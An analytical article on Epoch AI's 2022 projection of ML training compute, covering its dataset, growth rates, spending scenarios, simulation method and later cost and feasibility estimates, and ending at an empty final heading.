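# Epoch's 2022 projection of machine-learning training compute: method, uncertainty bounds and record

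## What did the report set out to project, and from what data?

*Projecting compute trends in Machine Learning* (2022), a report by the research organisation Epoch AI, projects the computation used to train machine-learning models up to 2080, based on seventy years of past growth. The researchers wanted to see when the largest training runs would reach the amounts of computation that might be enough for a transformative model, meaning an AI system with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Until about 2010, the computation in notable training runs grew roughly as fast as computer hardware improved. After 2010 it doubled more than three times as often, but the researchers did not expect this to last, because budgets cannot outgrow the economy for many years. Their projection therefore starts at the fast rate and shifts towards the slow one around an uncertain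 later time, called the reversion date.

### Training compute and how to measure its growth

Epoch projected training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* counts additions and multiplications separately, regardless of numerical precision. Developers often train a model several times to settle choices such as the number of layers, but papers seldom report those earlier runs, so the usual figures cover only the final run.

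Because the totals are huge, researchers write them as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than a run of 10^24. Exponents can also be fractional. For example, 10^25.90 is about 8 × 10^25.

If training compute doubles every 6 months, it grows by a factor of 4 each year. If it doubles every 20 months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/20), or about 1.5. Over a decade, the 6-month pace multiplies compute by about a million, and the 20-month pace by 64. The compute projected for a given year therefore depends mostly on how long the 6-month pace holds.

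### The 123 milestone systems

Both growth rates come from a dataset that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published in February 2022 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. It contains training compute estimates for 123 machine-learning systems. The series starts with Theseus, Claude Shannon's maze-solving robot of 1952 (InfoQ, 2022), and runs to early 2022.

To qualify, a system had to have an explicit learning component, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable for at least one of more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important gain in performance, or deployment in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onward had had little time to collect citations, so the team used its own judgement for these.

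Where a paper did not state its training compute, the team estimated it, either by counting the operations implied by the model's design and training schedule or by working from the training time and the speed of the hardware. For the second method, the team often assumed that the graphics processors ran at 10% of their capacity and often had to guess the processor model from the year of publication, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a shorter account of the same work. Sevilla and colleagues expected most estimates to be right within a factor of about two, a small error in a dataset that spans some twenty orders of magnitude.

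Selection bias is probably the bigger problem. The dataset overrepresents large, recent systems and systems described in English-language academic papers, and it omits commercial systems whose developers published nothing. The team thought a larger sample would include more small experiments, which would lengthen the pre-2010 doubling time slightly and shorten the recent one.

To measure growth, they dropped a handful of systems with unusually low compute and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against publication date. They got 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which meant repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

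| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The pace before 2010 roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The paper gives the doubling time for this period as about 20 months in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion; the projection uses 20. The faster pace after 2010 is called the deep learning trend, after the many-layered neural networks that came to dominate the field around then. Its starting point is debatable, since many people date deep learning from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, but the choice barely affects the fitted pace. With all systems included, the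 doubling time is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012.

The large-scale systems are harder to interpret. From late 2015, beginning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, some large companies trained models with two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the deep learning trend would give for the same year. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out these systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. Looser thresholds gave doubling times of up to 11.6 months, so the finding of slower growth does not depend on the exact threshold. They still said the slowdown might be noise, because there were so few systems. If it was real, they suggested, possible explanations included the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of training one model across many processors, limited budgets, and large models that nobody had disclosed.

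Epoch AI put the growth of training compute since 2010 at a factor of ten billion, but doubling every 5.6 months for twelve years gives a factor of only about 50 million. The jump to large-scale models accounts for the difference of roughly two orders of magnitude, which is about the size of the gap between those models and the rest.

The projection's headline numbers concern the largest model of each year, but its fast growth rate uses the 6-month doubling time of the deep learning era as a whole. At least one reader asked why it did not use the 10-month doubling time. Record-setting systems, those that used more compute than any before them, partly support the 6-month choice. Sevilla and colleagues found that these records doubled every 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016, and every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two successors to AlphaGo that used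 exceptionally large amounts of compute. With those two included, growth after 2016 looks slower. Each of these fits rests on fewer than ten systems, and the team warned against relying on records because a few outliers can dominate them.

Earlier estimates show that the doubling time of training compute can vary widely with the sample. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months, using about 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and concluded that growth had nearly stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years after 2018. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attributed both results to small samples that combined regular-scale and large-scale systems in a single trend. When they fitted a single trend to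 all their own data from AlexNet to AlphaZero (late 2012 to late 2017), they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the OpenAI figure.

### One half of Cotra's model

Epoch's researchers intended the projection for use in forecasts like Ajeya Cotra's of when it would become affordable to train a transformative model. Cotra drafted her report in 2020, while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Lennart Heim, who also worked on the dataset of milestone systems, described the structure of her model in *Transformative AI and Compute*. For any given year, it compares the compute that a transformative model would require with the compute that someone could afford.

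Cotra made six estimates of the necessary training compute, called biological anchors, by reasoning from biology, for instance from the computation a human brain performs while a child grows up or the computation that evolution performed. To estimate how much compute an actor could afford, Cotra multiplied three forecasts: how many FLOP a dollar buys, how many dollars an actor will spend on one training run, and how much further each FLOP goes than in 2020 because training methods have improved (algorithmic progress).

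Epoch's researchers kept the anchors but replaced the affordability forecasts with a single extrapolated curve. They did not forecast prices or budgets separately, since past growth in training compute already reflects both. This makes the projection simpler, because it does not require an estimate of what a chip will cost in 2045. But the curve does not show whether growth came mostly from rising budgets or from cheaper chips. It also leaves out algorithmic progress, because counting operations does not measure whether they have become more useful.

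### The published figures

The simulation produced 10,000 possible paths of training compute. The medians and ranges for each year's largest model are as follows, in powers of ten.

| Year | Median (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | Anchors reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.90 | 10^25.33 to 10^26.14 | 0 of 6 |
| 2030 | 10^28.67 | 10^26.71 to 10^29.47 | 0 of 6 |
| 2040 | 10^32.42 | 10^29.27 to 10^34.71 | 1 of 6 |
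| 2050 | 10^35.26 | 10^31.78 to 10^38.86 | 3 of 6 |
| 2080 | 10^43.32 | 10^39.04 to 10^48.18 | 6 of 6 |

Epoch AI did not label the ranges in this table, but they are presumably 95% intervals, because it labeled the ranges for the anchor dates that way.

The median projection rises by 2.77 orders of magnitude from 2025 to 2030, doubling about every 6.5 months. Growth then slows, with a doubling time of about 13 months in the 2040s. The uncertainty range also widens quickly, from less than one order of magnitude in 2025 to more than nine in 2080. In 2030 it extends almost two orders of magnitude below the median and less than one above it, so on these figures a large shortfall that year was much more likely than a large overshoot.

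Epoch then read off when the paths cross Cotra's anchors.

| Anchor | Date of crossing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | August 2030 | January 2029 to May 2038 |
| Median, about 10^34.36 FLOP | August 2046 | June 2039 to July 2060 |
| Highest | May 2072 | January 2057 to June 2089 |

The intervals are wide, 21 years for the median anchor, but they include only uncertainty about the two growth rates and the reversion date. Each anchor enters as a single number, the median of what Cotra thought it might require, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about that requirement. They also leave out the larger uncertainty about whether biology is any guide to how much compute a transformative model needs.

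Leaving out algorithmic progress also makes the projected dates considerably later. According to Heim, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given task every two to three years, up to a total reduction of one to five orders of magnitude. Halving every 2.5 years would reduce the compute needed by about 2.4 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2040, if progress did not reach that limit first. Adding this to the median projection for 2040 gives the equivalent of 10^34.8 FLOP, which exceeds the median anchor more than six years before the published date.

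### A projection and not a prediction

Epoch's researchers said they were offering "projections, not predictions". Their projections show what the trends of the past 70 years would imply if simply extended. A prediction would have been their best guess about future training runs given everything they knew, including reasons to think the trends would break, and they did not claim to have made one. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since the reversion date already involves judgement about the future, but it means the later rows of the table show extended trends rather than the researchers' best guesses.

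The researchers doubted the figures as predictions mainly because of Moore's law. The projection has growth slow towards a doubling every 20 months, which assumes that hardware will keep improving at about its historical rate for decades. They thought Moore's law would probably break down in some important way within that time. If it did, and if budgets grew only as fast as the economy, training compute would take substantially longer than 20 months to double. The projected compute would then be too high and the anchor dates too early. The missing algorithmic progress makes the anchor dates too late, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

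Epoch's median projection rises by more than seventeen orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2080, which on a rough comparison is more than Cotra's own assumptions allow. As Heim described them, the FLOP that a dollar buys would level off after six orders of magnitude of improvement by 2100, and spending on a single run could rise to about 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Heim put the most expensive published run at about $1 million, so spending could grow by about another six orders of magnitude, economic growth included. Together, hardware and spending could raise training compute by perhaps twelve or thirteen orders of magnitude from its 2020 level.

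## How did hardware and spending limits decide when fast growth would end?

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the end of fast growth from what training runs would cost. The compute of a run equals the dollars spent on it multiplied by the number of operations that each dollar buys. When compute grows faster than hardware gets cheaper, budgets have to make up the difference, and the budget for a single run cannot outgrow the economy for long. In orders of magnitude per year:

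growth in spending = growth in compute − growth in operations per dollar

The fast trend can last until the largest training run costs as much as anyone would pay. The number of years this takes is the gap between today's cost and that ceiling, divided by the yearly growth in spending, with both measured in orders of magnitude.

### Early estimates of the limit

In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. They attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. They expected cost eventually to limit the number of chips, and physics to limit the efficiency of each chip. But they thought the trend could continue for several more years, because the hardware behind the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the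 world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the fast growth in training compute could continue for another 3.5 to 10 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the largest run at the time, had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Carey set the spending ceiling at 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, roughly the share that the US government spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The cost of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but only every 12 years more recently. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years and reach the ceiling in 5 to 6 years. A private company, which Carey assumed could spend at most $20 billion, would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised hardware that made computation a further thousand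 times cheaper would add 3 to 4 years.

A formula in Carey's footnotes contains a small error. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, or 1.03 orders of magnitude per year, but the formula uses 0.97 as the yearly rate. With the correct rate, the trend reaches the $200 billion ceiling in 4.5 to 5.5 years.

In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser priced the OpenAI trend at Google's cloud rates. A training run on the trend line would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, about $13 billion (as much as the search for the Higgs boson) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Cheaper computation would delay that last date only to November 2026 if operations per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if they doubled every two years. The delay is short because, as in the subtraction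 above, a 3.4-month doubling time means compute grows by 1.06 orders of magnitude a year, and a two-year doubling in operations per dollar offsets only 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

Chips would run out at about the same time. In CSET's *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser estimated that by the end of 2025 a single training run on the trend line would need every accelerator (a chip specialised for machine learning) in every data centre for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would move this date by only a year. They also described how hard it is to split one model across thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to one another. They expected growth to slow gradually rather than stop abruptly, and it also slows gradually in Epoch's simulation.

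Growth at the OpenAI pace ended long before spending reached its limit. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line projected for its 2020 release date, and Lohn and Musser thought it had probably cost about $4.6 million. A spending ceiling gives only the latest date by which growth must slow. Something else can slow it sooner, which is why Carey called the results upper bounds. Epoch's researchers used the same kind of calculation to estimate when the slowdown would actually come, a more demanding use of it.

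### The three scenarios

Epoch AI's researchers repeated Carey's analysis with their own doubling time of 6 months, or 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. They varied how fast computation would get cheaper and how many years specialised chips would add to the period of fast growth.

| Scenario | Cost of computation falls tenfold in | Required growth in spending (orders of magnitude a year) | Years added by chips | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
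|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 0.52 | 0 | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 0.46 | 3 | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 0.35 | 6 | 18 years | 0.05 |

In the bearish scenario, operations per dollar grow by one twelfth (0.08) of an order of magnitude a year. Spending must therefore grow by 0.52 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.3, and after eight years the largest run costs 4.15 orders of magnitude more. Excluding the years added by chips, spending grows by 0.46 orders of magnitude a year for nine years in the middle scenario, or 4.13 in total, and by 0.35 a year for twelve years in the bullish scenario, or 4.22 in total. All three scenarios thus allow spending to grow by about 4.2 orders of magnitude, but differ in how quickly it reaches that limit.

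The main text of Epoch's report does not state a starting cost or a spending ceiling, but Carey's figures match the durations in its scenarios. Growth from $10 million to $200 billion is 4.3 orders of magnitude, which would take 8.3, 9.4 and 12.2 years at the three growth rates. The scenarios give 8, 9 and 12 years, so Epoch's researchers seem to have kept Carey's government-sized ceiling. With Carey's $20 billion limit for private companies, the durations would have been 6.4, 7.2 and 9.4 years, not counting any time added by specialised chips.

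Because spending grows exponentially, even large errors in these dollar figures change the dates only modestly. If the starting cost or the ceiling is wrong by a factor of ten, the end of fast growth moves by 1.9 years in the bearish scenario and 2.8 in the bullish one. Letting the ceiling rise with an economy that grows 3% a year adds less than half a year.

The extra years attributed to specialised chips are harder to justify. By the same arithmetic, the chips would have to make computation about 24 times cheaper, on top of the ordinary trend, to add 3 years in the middle scenario, and about 130 times cheaper to add 6 years in the bullish one. Carey's thousandfold improvement would have added 6.5 years in the middle scenario and 8.5 in the bullish one, so Epoch's researchers were more cautious than Carey's example would have allowed.

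### Guessed weights and a missing budget check

To get a single prior over reversion dates, Epoch AI's researchers drew a distribution for each scenario and mixed the three in proportion to the weights:

prior = 0.75 × bearish + 0.20 × middle + 0.05 × bullish

About three quarters of the simulated paths draw their reversion date from the bearish distribution. The weighted average of the three durations is 9.3 years, which puts the reversion date around 2031. The researchers called the weights their best guesses and published a notebook in which readers can try others. They gave no argument in the report for putting 75% on the slowest hardware progress.

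Later measurements suggest that this was too pessimistic about hardware. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, used an estimate that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. At that rate, the cost of computation falls tenfold every 7 years, as in the middle scenario. The interval for a tenfold fall is about 5 to 10 years, which excludes the bearish scenario's 12. However, the central date barely changes. With a tenfold fall every 7 years and no extra years for specialised chips, fast growth would last 9.4 years, almost the same as the weighted average, because the researchers' low estimate of ordinary hardware progress roughly offset the extra years they gave to specialised chips.

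A reader who rejects the assumptions about compute prices and budgets has no reason to accept the date around which growth slows. Epoch's researchers could reply that they did not forecast prices or spending because these affect only that date.

The projection uses budgets only to set the date when fast growth ends, which also creates an inconsistency. After that date, growth moves towards a doubling every 20 months, or 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. In the bearish scenario, hardware provides only 0.08 of that 0.18, so spending would have to keep growing by about 25% a year after it had already reached 1% of GDP. After ten years, the largest run would be about nine times as expensive. Spending would have to grow by about 9% a year in the middle scenario and could fall in the bullish one. The simulation does not check whether anyone could afford the later part of a path, although the bearish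 scenario has the most weight and its later growth is the hardest to pay for.

### What frontier runs cost in 2025 and 2026

If the largest run cost $10 million at the start of 2022, the three growth rates imply that it would cost about $650 million by mid-2025 in the bearish scenario, $400 million in the middle one and $170 million in the bullish one. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. It got this figure both by pricing the chip time at rental rates and by adding up hardware depreciation and electricity. The most uncertain input is the estimate of 246 million chip-hours, which is based on xAI's often vague public statements, and both methods use it, so their agreement does not show that it is right.

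Other estimates are of a similar size. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on all the final training runs behind its released models, such as GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier had guessed that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. It also cited Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. The known estimates do not support his figure. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's cost estimates, reports that the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026, roughly ten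 times the cost of GPT-4.

The implied cost for 2025 was thus about right, but costs started higher than $10 million and grew much more slowly than the bearish scenario requires. Scharre used an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's final training run, which OpenAI finished in 2022. From that level, costs rose about tenfold in three years, or 0.33 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.52 in the bearish scenario. Two estimates from 2024 fall between these rates, Scharre's at 0.37 and Epoch's at 0.40. At 0.40, the cost of a run would rise from $490 million in mid-2025 to $200 billion around the start of 2032, close to the weighted average of Epoch's scenarios.

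The end date depends heavily on whether the $200 billion ceiling covers more than the final training run. OpenAI spent $500 million on final runs in 2024, about 10% of its spending on research and development compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If the $200 billion had to cover all research and development compute at the same ratio, the final run could cost only $20 billion, and spending would reach that level around 2029. Including salaries would lower the limit further. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* puts staff at 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a model.

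Cottier's study also shows that spending may reach its limit later only because it grows more slowly, which slows the growth of compute too. If spending grew at the average rate for all systems, 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, the most expensive run would cost 1% of US GDP in 2032. For the largest systems, Epoch AI found growth of only about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which moved Cottier's best guess to 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. At that slower rate, with hardware improving by about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, compute would double only about every 11 months.

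### Limits on power, chips, data and time

Later researchers estimated some of these limits directly. Scharre started from GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and assumed that compute would double every 7 months and cost every 9.7 months. On those trends, a training run in 2030 would use 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP and cost $50 billion. In a second projection, the doubling time for cost lengthens by 1.5 months each year, and hardware improvement slows from 2027 and stops by 2035 as transistors approach the size of an atom. The 2030 run would then use 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP and cost $4.3 billion. Scharre called the lengthening arbitrary, and $4.3 billion is far below the tens of billions that Scharre thought a large company could spend. The lower figure therefore shows the effect of a gradual slowdown but is weak evidence for where a ceiling lies.

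Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined how much scaling would be physically possible if developers were willing to pay for it. It covered four constraints and gave two estimates for power.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
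| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the minimum time needed to pass data through a model. A larger model takes longer for each step, which limits the number of steps in a training run of a few months. Considering all the constraints, Epoch's researchers concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. They thought power would likely be the first limit, followed by chips.

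The researchers estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on a cluster that drew 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. They expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. They thought that by 2030 a single site could have 2 to 5 gigawatts and a network of sites could have about 8.

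The 2030 figures compare with the 2022 projection as follows.

| Projection for 2030 | FLOP | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022: median and range | 4.7 × 10^28 | 10^28.67 (10^26.71 to 10^29.47) |
| Scharre, trend continues | 2.8 × 10^29 | 10^29.45 |
| Scharre, slower spending and hardware | 1.9 × 10^28 | 10^28.28 |
| Epoch AI, 2024: feasible | 2 × 10^29 | 10^29.30 |

All the later figures fall within the 2022 range. The feasible run is about four times the 2022 median, and Scharre's lower projection is about 40% of that median. Scharre's plain trend projection almost reaches the top of the range, which leaves little room for growth faster than the existing trend. The bottom of the range, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is about a twentieth of even the lowest power-based estimate, so compute would end up there only if developers chose to build less than was physically possible.

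Developers might have financial reasons not to attempt runs this large. Epoch AI estimated that the cluster for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Scharre's figure of $50 billion for a somewhat larger run includes only the share of the hardware's cost that matches the part of its life used by the run. Developers would reach a spending limit years earlier if it applied to the money needed to buy the cluster rather than the cost charged to one run. Epoch's researchers also questioned whether 1% of GDP was a ceiling. They argued that AI able to replace human workers could justify trillions of dollars of investment, since workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year.

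Longer training runs have contributed to growth, but they also have a limit. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. A developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. On the existing trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If compute grows fourfold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth would slow to about 2.9 times a year once runs stopped getting longer, a doubling time of roughly 8 months. Developers could keep up the old pace by buying more chips, but they would then reach the spending limit sooner.

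Forecasts from 2025 differ on how soon growth will slow. In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI judged that growth in compute, investment and power would probably continue to 2030, though a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or energy could interrupt it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's own spending forecasts into compute, assuming that hardware keeps improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. Under that assumption, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. These figures cover experiments as well as final training runs, so they do not give the size of the largest run in 2030.

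Spending had not slowed by late 2026. In Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, data from November 2026 show Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a pace of nearly $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If that pace kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass Carey's $200 billion around the end of 2027. This spending includes the cost of running models for customers, so Anthropic could reach $200 billion without any single training run costing close to that much.

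## How does the simulation produce a path and an interval?

Each simulated path needs a fast growth rate, a slow growth rate and a reversion date. Epoch AI's researchers drew all three at random, computed a path from them and repeated this 10,000 times. The basic equation is exponential growth:

C(t) = C(0) × e^(g × t)

C(t) is training compute after t years, C(0) is the starting level, e is about 2.718, and g is the growth rate. A doubling time of D years gives g = ln 2 / D, so g is 1.39 a year if compute doubles every 6 months and 0.42 if it doubles every 20 months. Dividing these rates by ln 10, or about 2.30, gives the 0.60 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year used above.

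### Fitting the two rates

The researchers got the fast rate from the same kind of straight-line fit as in the trend study, using the systems published after 2010:

log C(t) = β + g_DL × t

Here β sets the height of the line, and the slope, g_DL, is the growth rate of the deep learning era. Epoch fitted the line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the data points. A similar fit to the older systems gives g_M, the pre-2010 growth rate. Before fitting the lines for each path, Epoch resampled the systems of each era with replacement, so some systems appeared several times and others not at all. The slopes therefore differ from path to path.

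They did not use g_M directly. They averaged it with g_20, the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time:

g_slow = √(g_M × g_20)

This is a geometric mean, the square root of a product. The researchers used it because Moore's law is much better established than a fit to so few early systems would suggest. Averaging changes the central value only slightly, from the 21.3 months that Sevilla and colleagues found to 20.6, but it narrows their 95% interval from 17.0–29.3 months to 18.4–24.2. Over fifty years of growth at the slow rate, the ends of the original interval differ by 4.5 orders of magnitude, and those of the averaged interval by 2.3. The assumption about Moore's law therefore removes about half of this part of the uncertainty.

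### Blending them around the reversion date

Next comes the reversion date R, drawn from the prior that the researchers built from the hardware and spending scenarios. It determines a weight w(t) between 0 and 1, and the weight determines the growth rate at each date:

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))

g(t) = g_DL^w(t) × g_slow^(1 − w(t))

In these two formulas, t is the calendar year and exp(x) means e^x. A weight of 1 gives the fast rate, and a weight of 0 gives the slow rate. At a weight of 1/2, with doubling times of 6 and 20 months, compute doubles every √(6 × 20) = 11.0 months. An ordinary average of the two rates would give a doubling time of 9.2 months, so the geometric blend slows growth somewhat sooner.

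The weight follows the right half of a bell curve, although the researchers called it "logistic-like". It starts at 1 in 2022 and begins falling immediately, so every path slows a little from the first year.

### One path, with reversion in 2030

If R = 2030 and the doubling times are exactly 6 and 20 months, then in 2025, three years after the start, the weight is exp(−9/128) = 0.93 and growth has slowed from 0.60 to 0.55 orders of magnitude a year. Growth averages 0.586 over those three years, so compute rises by 1.76 orders of magnitude. It averages 0.467 between 2025 and 2030, which adds 2.33 orders of magnitude, and 0.262 in the 2030s, which adds 2.62.

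| Year | Weight | Doubling time at that date (months) | Total growth since 2022 (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0.93 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 2030 | 0.61 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| 2040 | 0.08 | 18.2 | 6.7 |
| 2050 | 0.00 | 20.0 | 8.6 |

Converting growth into FLOP also requires the starting level, C(2022), which Epoch AI did not state. Subtracting 1.76 orders of magnitude from the published 2025 median of 10^25.90 FLOP gives about 10^24.1. This is plausible, because the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record-setting systems reaches about 10^24 FLOP by early 2022. From that starting level, the worked path reaches 10^28.2 FLOP in 2030 and 10^30.9 in 2040. These values are below the published medians, by less than half an order of magnitude in 2030 and about one and a half in 2040.

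### Where the formulas and the results disagree

The researchers wrote that the weight equals 1/2 at the reversion date. By the printed formula it is exp(−1/2), or 0.61, as in the table. The weight falls to 1/2 only after 1.18 times as many years, which for R = 2030 means the middle of 2031. A formula that does what they described is

w(t) = 2^(−((t − 2022) / (R − 2022))²)

It would lower the worked path by 0.2 orders of magnitude in 2030 and 0.5 in 2040, which is small compared with the published range of more than five orders of magnitude for 2040.

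A more serious problem is the formula for the path itself:

C_j = C(2022) × e^(g_j × t)

The subscript j numbers the paths, g_j is the blended rate for path j, and t here must mean years since 2022. Read literally, the formula multiplies the rate at a given date by all the time elapsed, as if the slowed rate had applied from the beginning. The path in the worked example would then rise by 8 × 0.375 = 3.0 orders of magnitude by 2030, instead of 4.1. It would less than double from 2030 to 2036, although the slowest rate in the blend doubles compute every 20 months. The researchers presumably added up the growth over time, using the rate at each date, and simplified the notation.

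The published medians support this reading. The table below gives the growth in each period in orders of magnitude. The last column shows a second accumulating path, with a fast doubling time of 5.6 months, a slow doubling time of 14 months and a reversion date of 2032.

| Period | Published median | Worked path, accumulating | Worked path, literal formula | Second path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
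| 2030–2040 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 2040–2050 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 2050–2060 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 2060–2070 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 2070–2080 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The literal formula fails badly in the 2030s. The accumulating version produces a curve of the right shape, but with a 20-month slow pace it falls well short of the published medians. By the 2070s nearly all paths should have settled at a doubling time close to 20 months, yet the published median grows by 2.53 orders of magnitude over that decade, doubling about every 14 months.

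One possible cause is late reversion dates in the prior, which would keep many paths growing faster than the slow rate for decades. But even a path that reverts in 2040, the bullish scenario's date, doubles only every 19.7 months by 2075. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, a path would have to revert around 2055 to double every 14 months by 2075. Late dates also cannot easily explain the bottom of the published range, which should contain the paths that slowed early but also doubles every 14 to 16 months in each decade from 2030 on.

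The second path uses a faster slow rate and fits the published median better, with total growth from 2025 to 2080 within 0.2 orders of magnitude of the median's. However, to get an average doubling time of 14 months by the researchers' method, the fitted pre-2010 doubling time would have to be about 10 months, far outside the interval that Sevilla and colleagues reported. The code may have used different data for the early period, or a different average. Checking this would require the authors' notebook.

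The discrepancy matters most for the later anchors. If the slow pace had really been 20 months, the median projection for 2080 would be several orders of magnitude lower and would cross the higher anchors decades later. The figures for 2025 and 2030 would change much less.

### From 10,000 paths to an interval

The simulation yields 10,000 values of compute at each date. The median is the middle value, and a 95% interval leaves out the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The median curve doesn't have to follow any single path, because a different path can be in the middle at each date.

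Epoch AI's caption for the chart of these paths describes the shaded band as two standard deviations around the median. The ranges in the table are not symmetric around the median on a log scale, so they cannot have been calculated that way from the logarithms. But they match the 95% intervals for the anchor dates. For example, the range for 2060 starts at 10^34.35 FLOP, almost exactly the median anchor, and the published interval for crossing that anchor ends in July 2060.

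The width of the interval comes from three random inputs: the fast rate, the slow rate and the reversion date. In the early years, the lower bound depends mainly on the reversion date. With the worked path's growth rates, reversion in 2024 would give 10^25.5 FLOP in 2025, close to the published lower bound of 10^25.33. The upper bound depends more on the fast rate. Between 2025 and 2030 the upper bound rises by 3.33 orders of magnitude, doubling every 5.4 months, so the paths near it hardly slow in those years. That doubling time is within the interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months that Sevilla and colleagues gave for all 98 systems since 2010. If the resampled rates had varied as much as their interval for regular-scale systems, 4.3 to 9.0 months, the upper bound would probably have been higher.

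The researchers drew the growth rates and the reversion date independently, although their own budget argument links the two because faster growth uses up the available money sooner. In the bearish scenario, a 5-month doubling time would shorten the period of fast growth from 8 years to about 6.5. Some of the highest simulated paths combine very fast growth with a late reversion date, which the spending limit should make less likely, so in this respect the interval is too wide at the top.

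### What the interval omits

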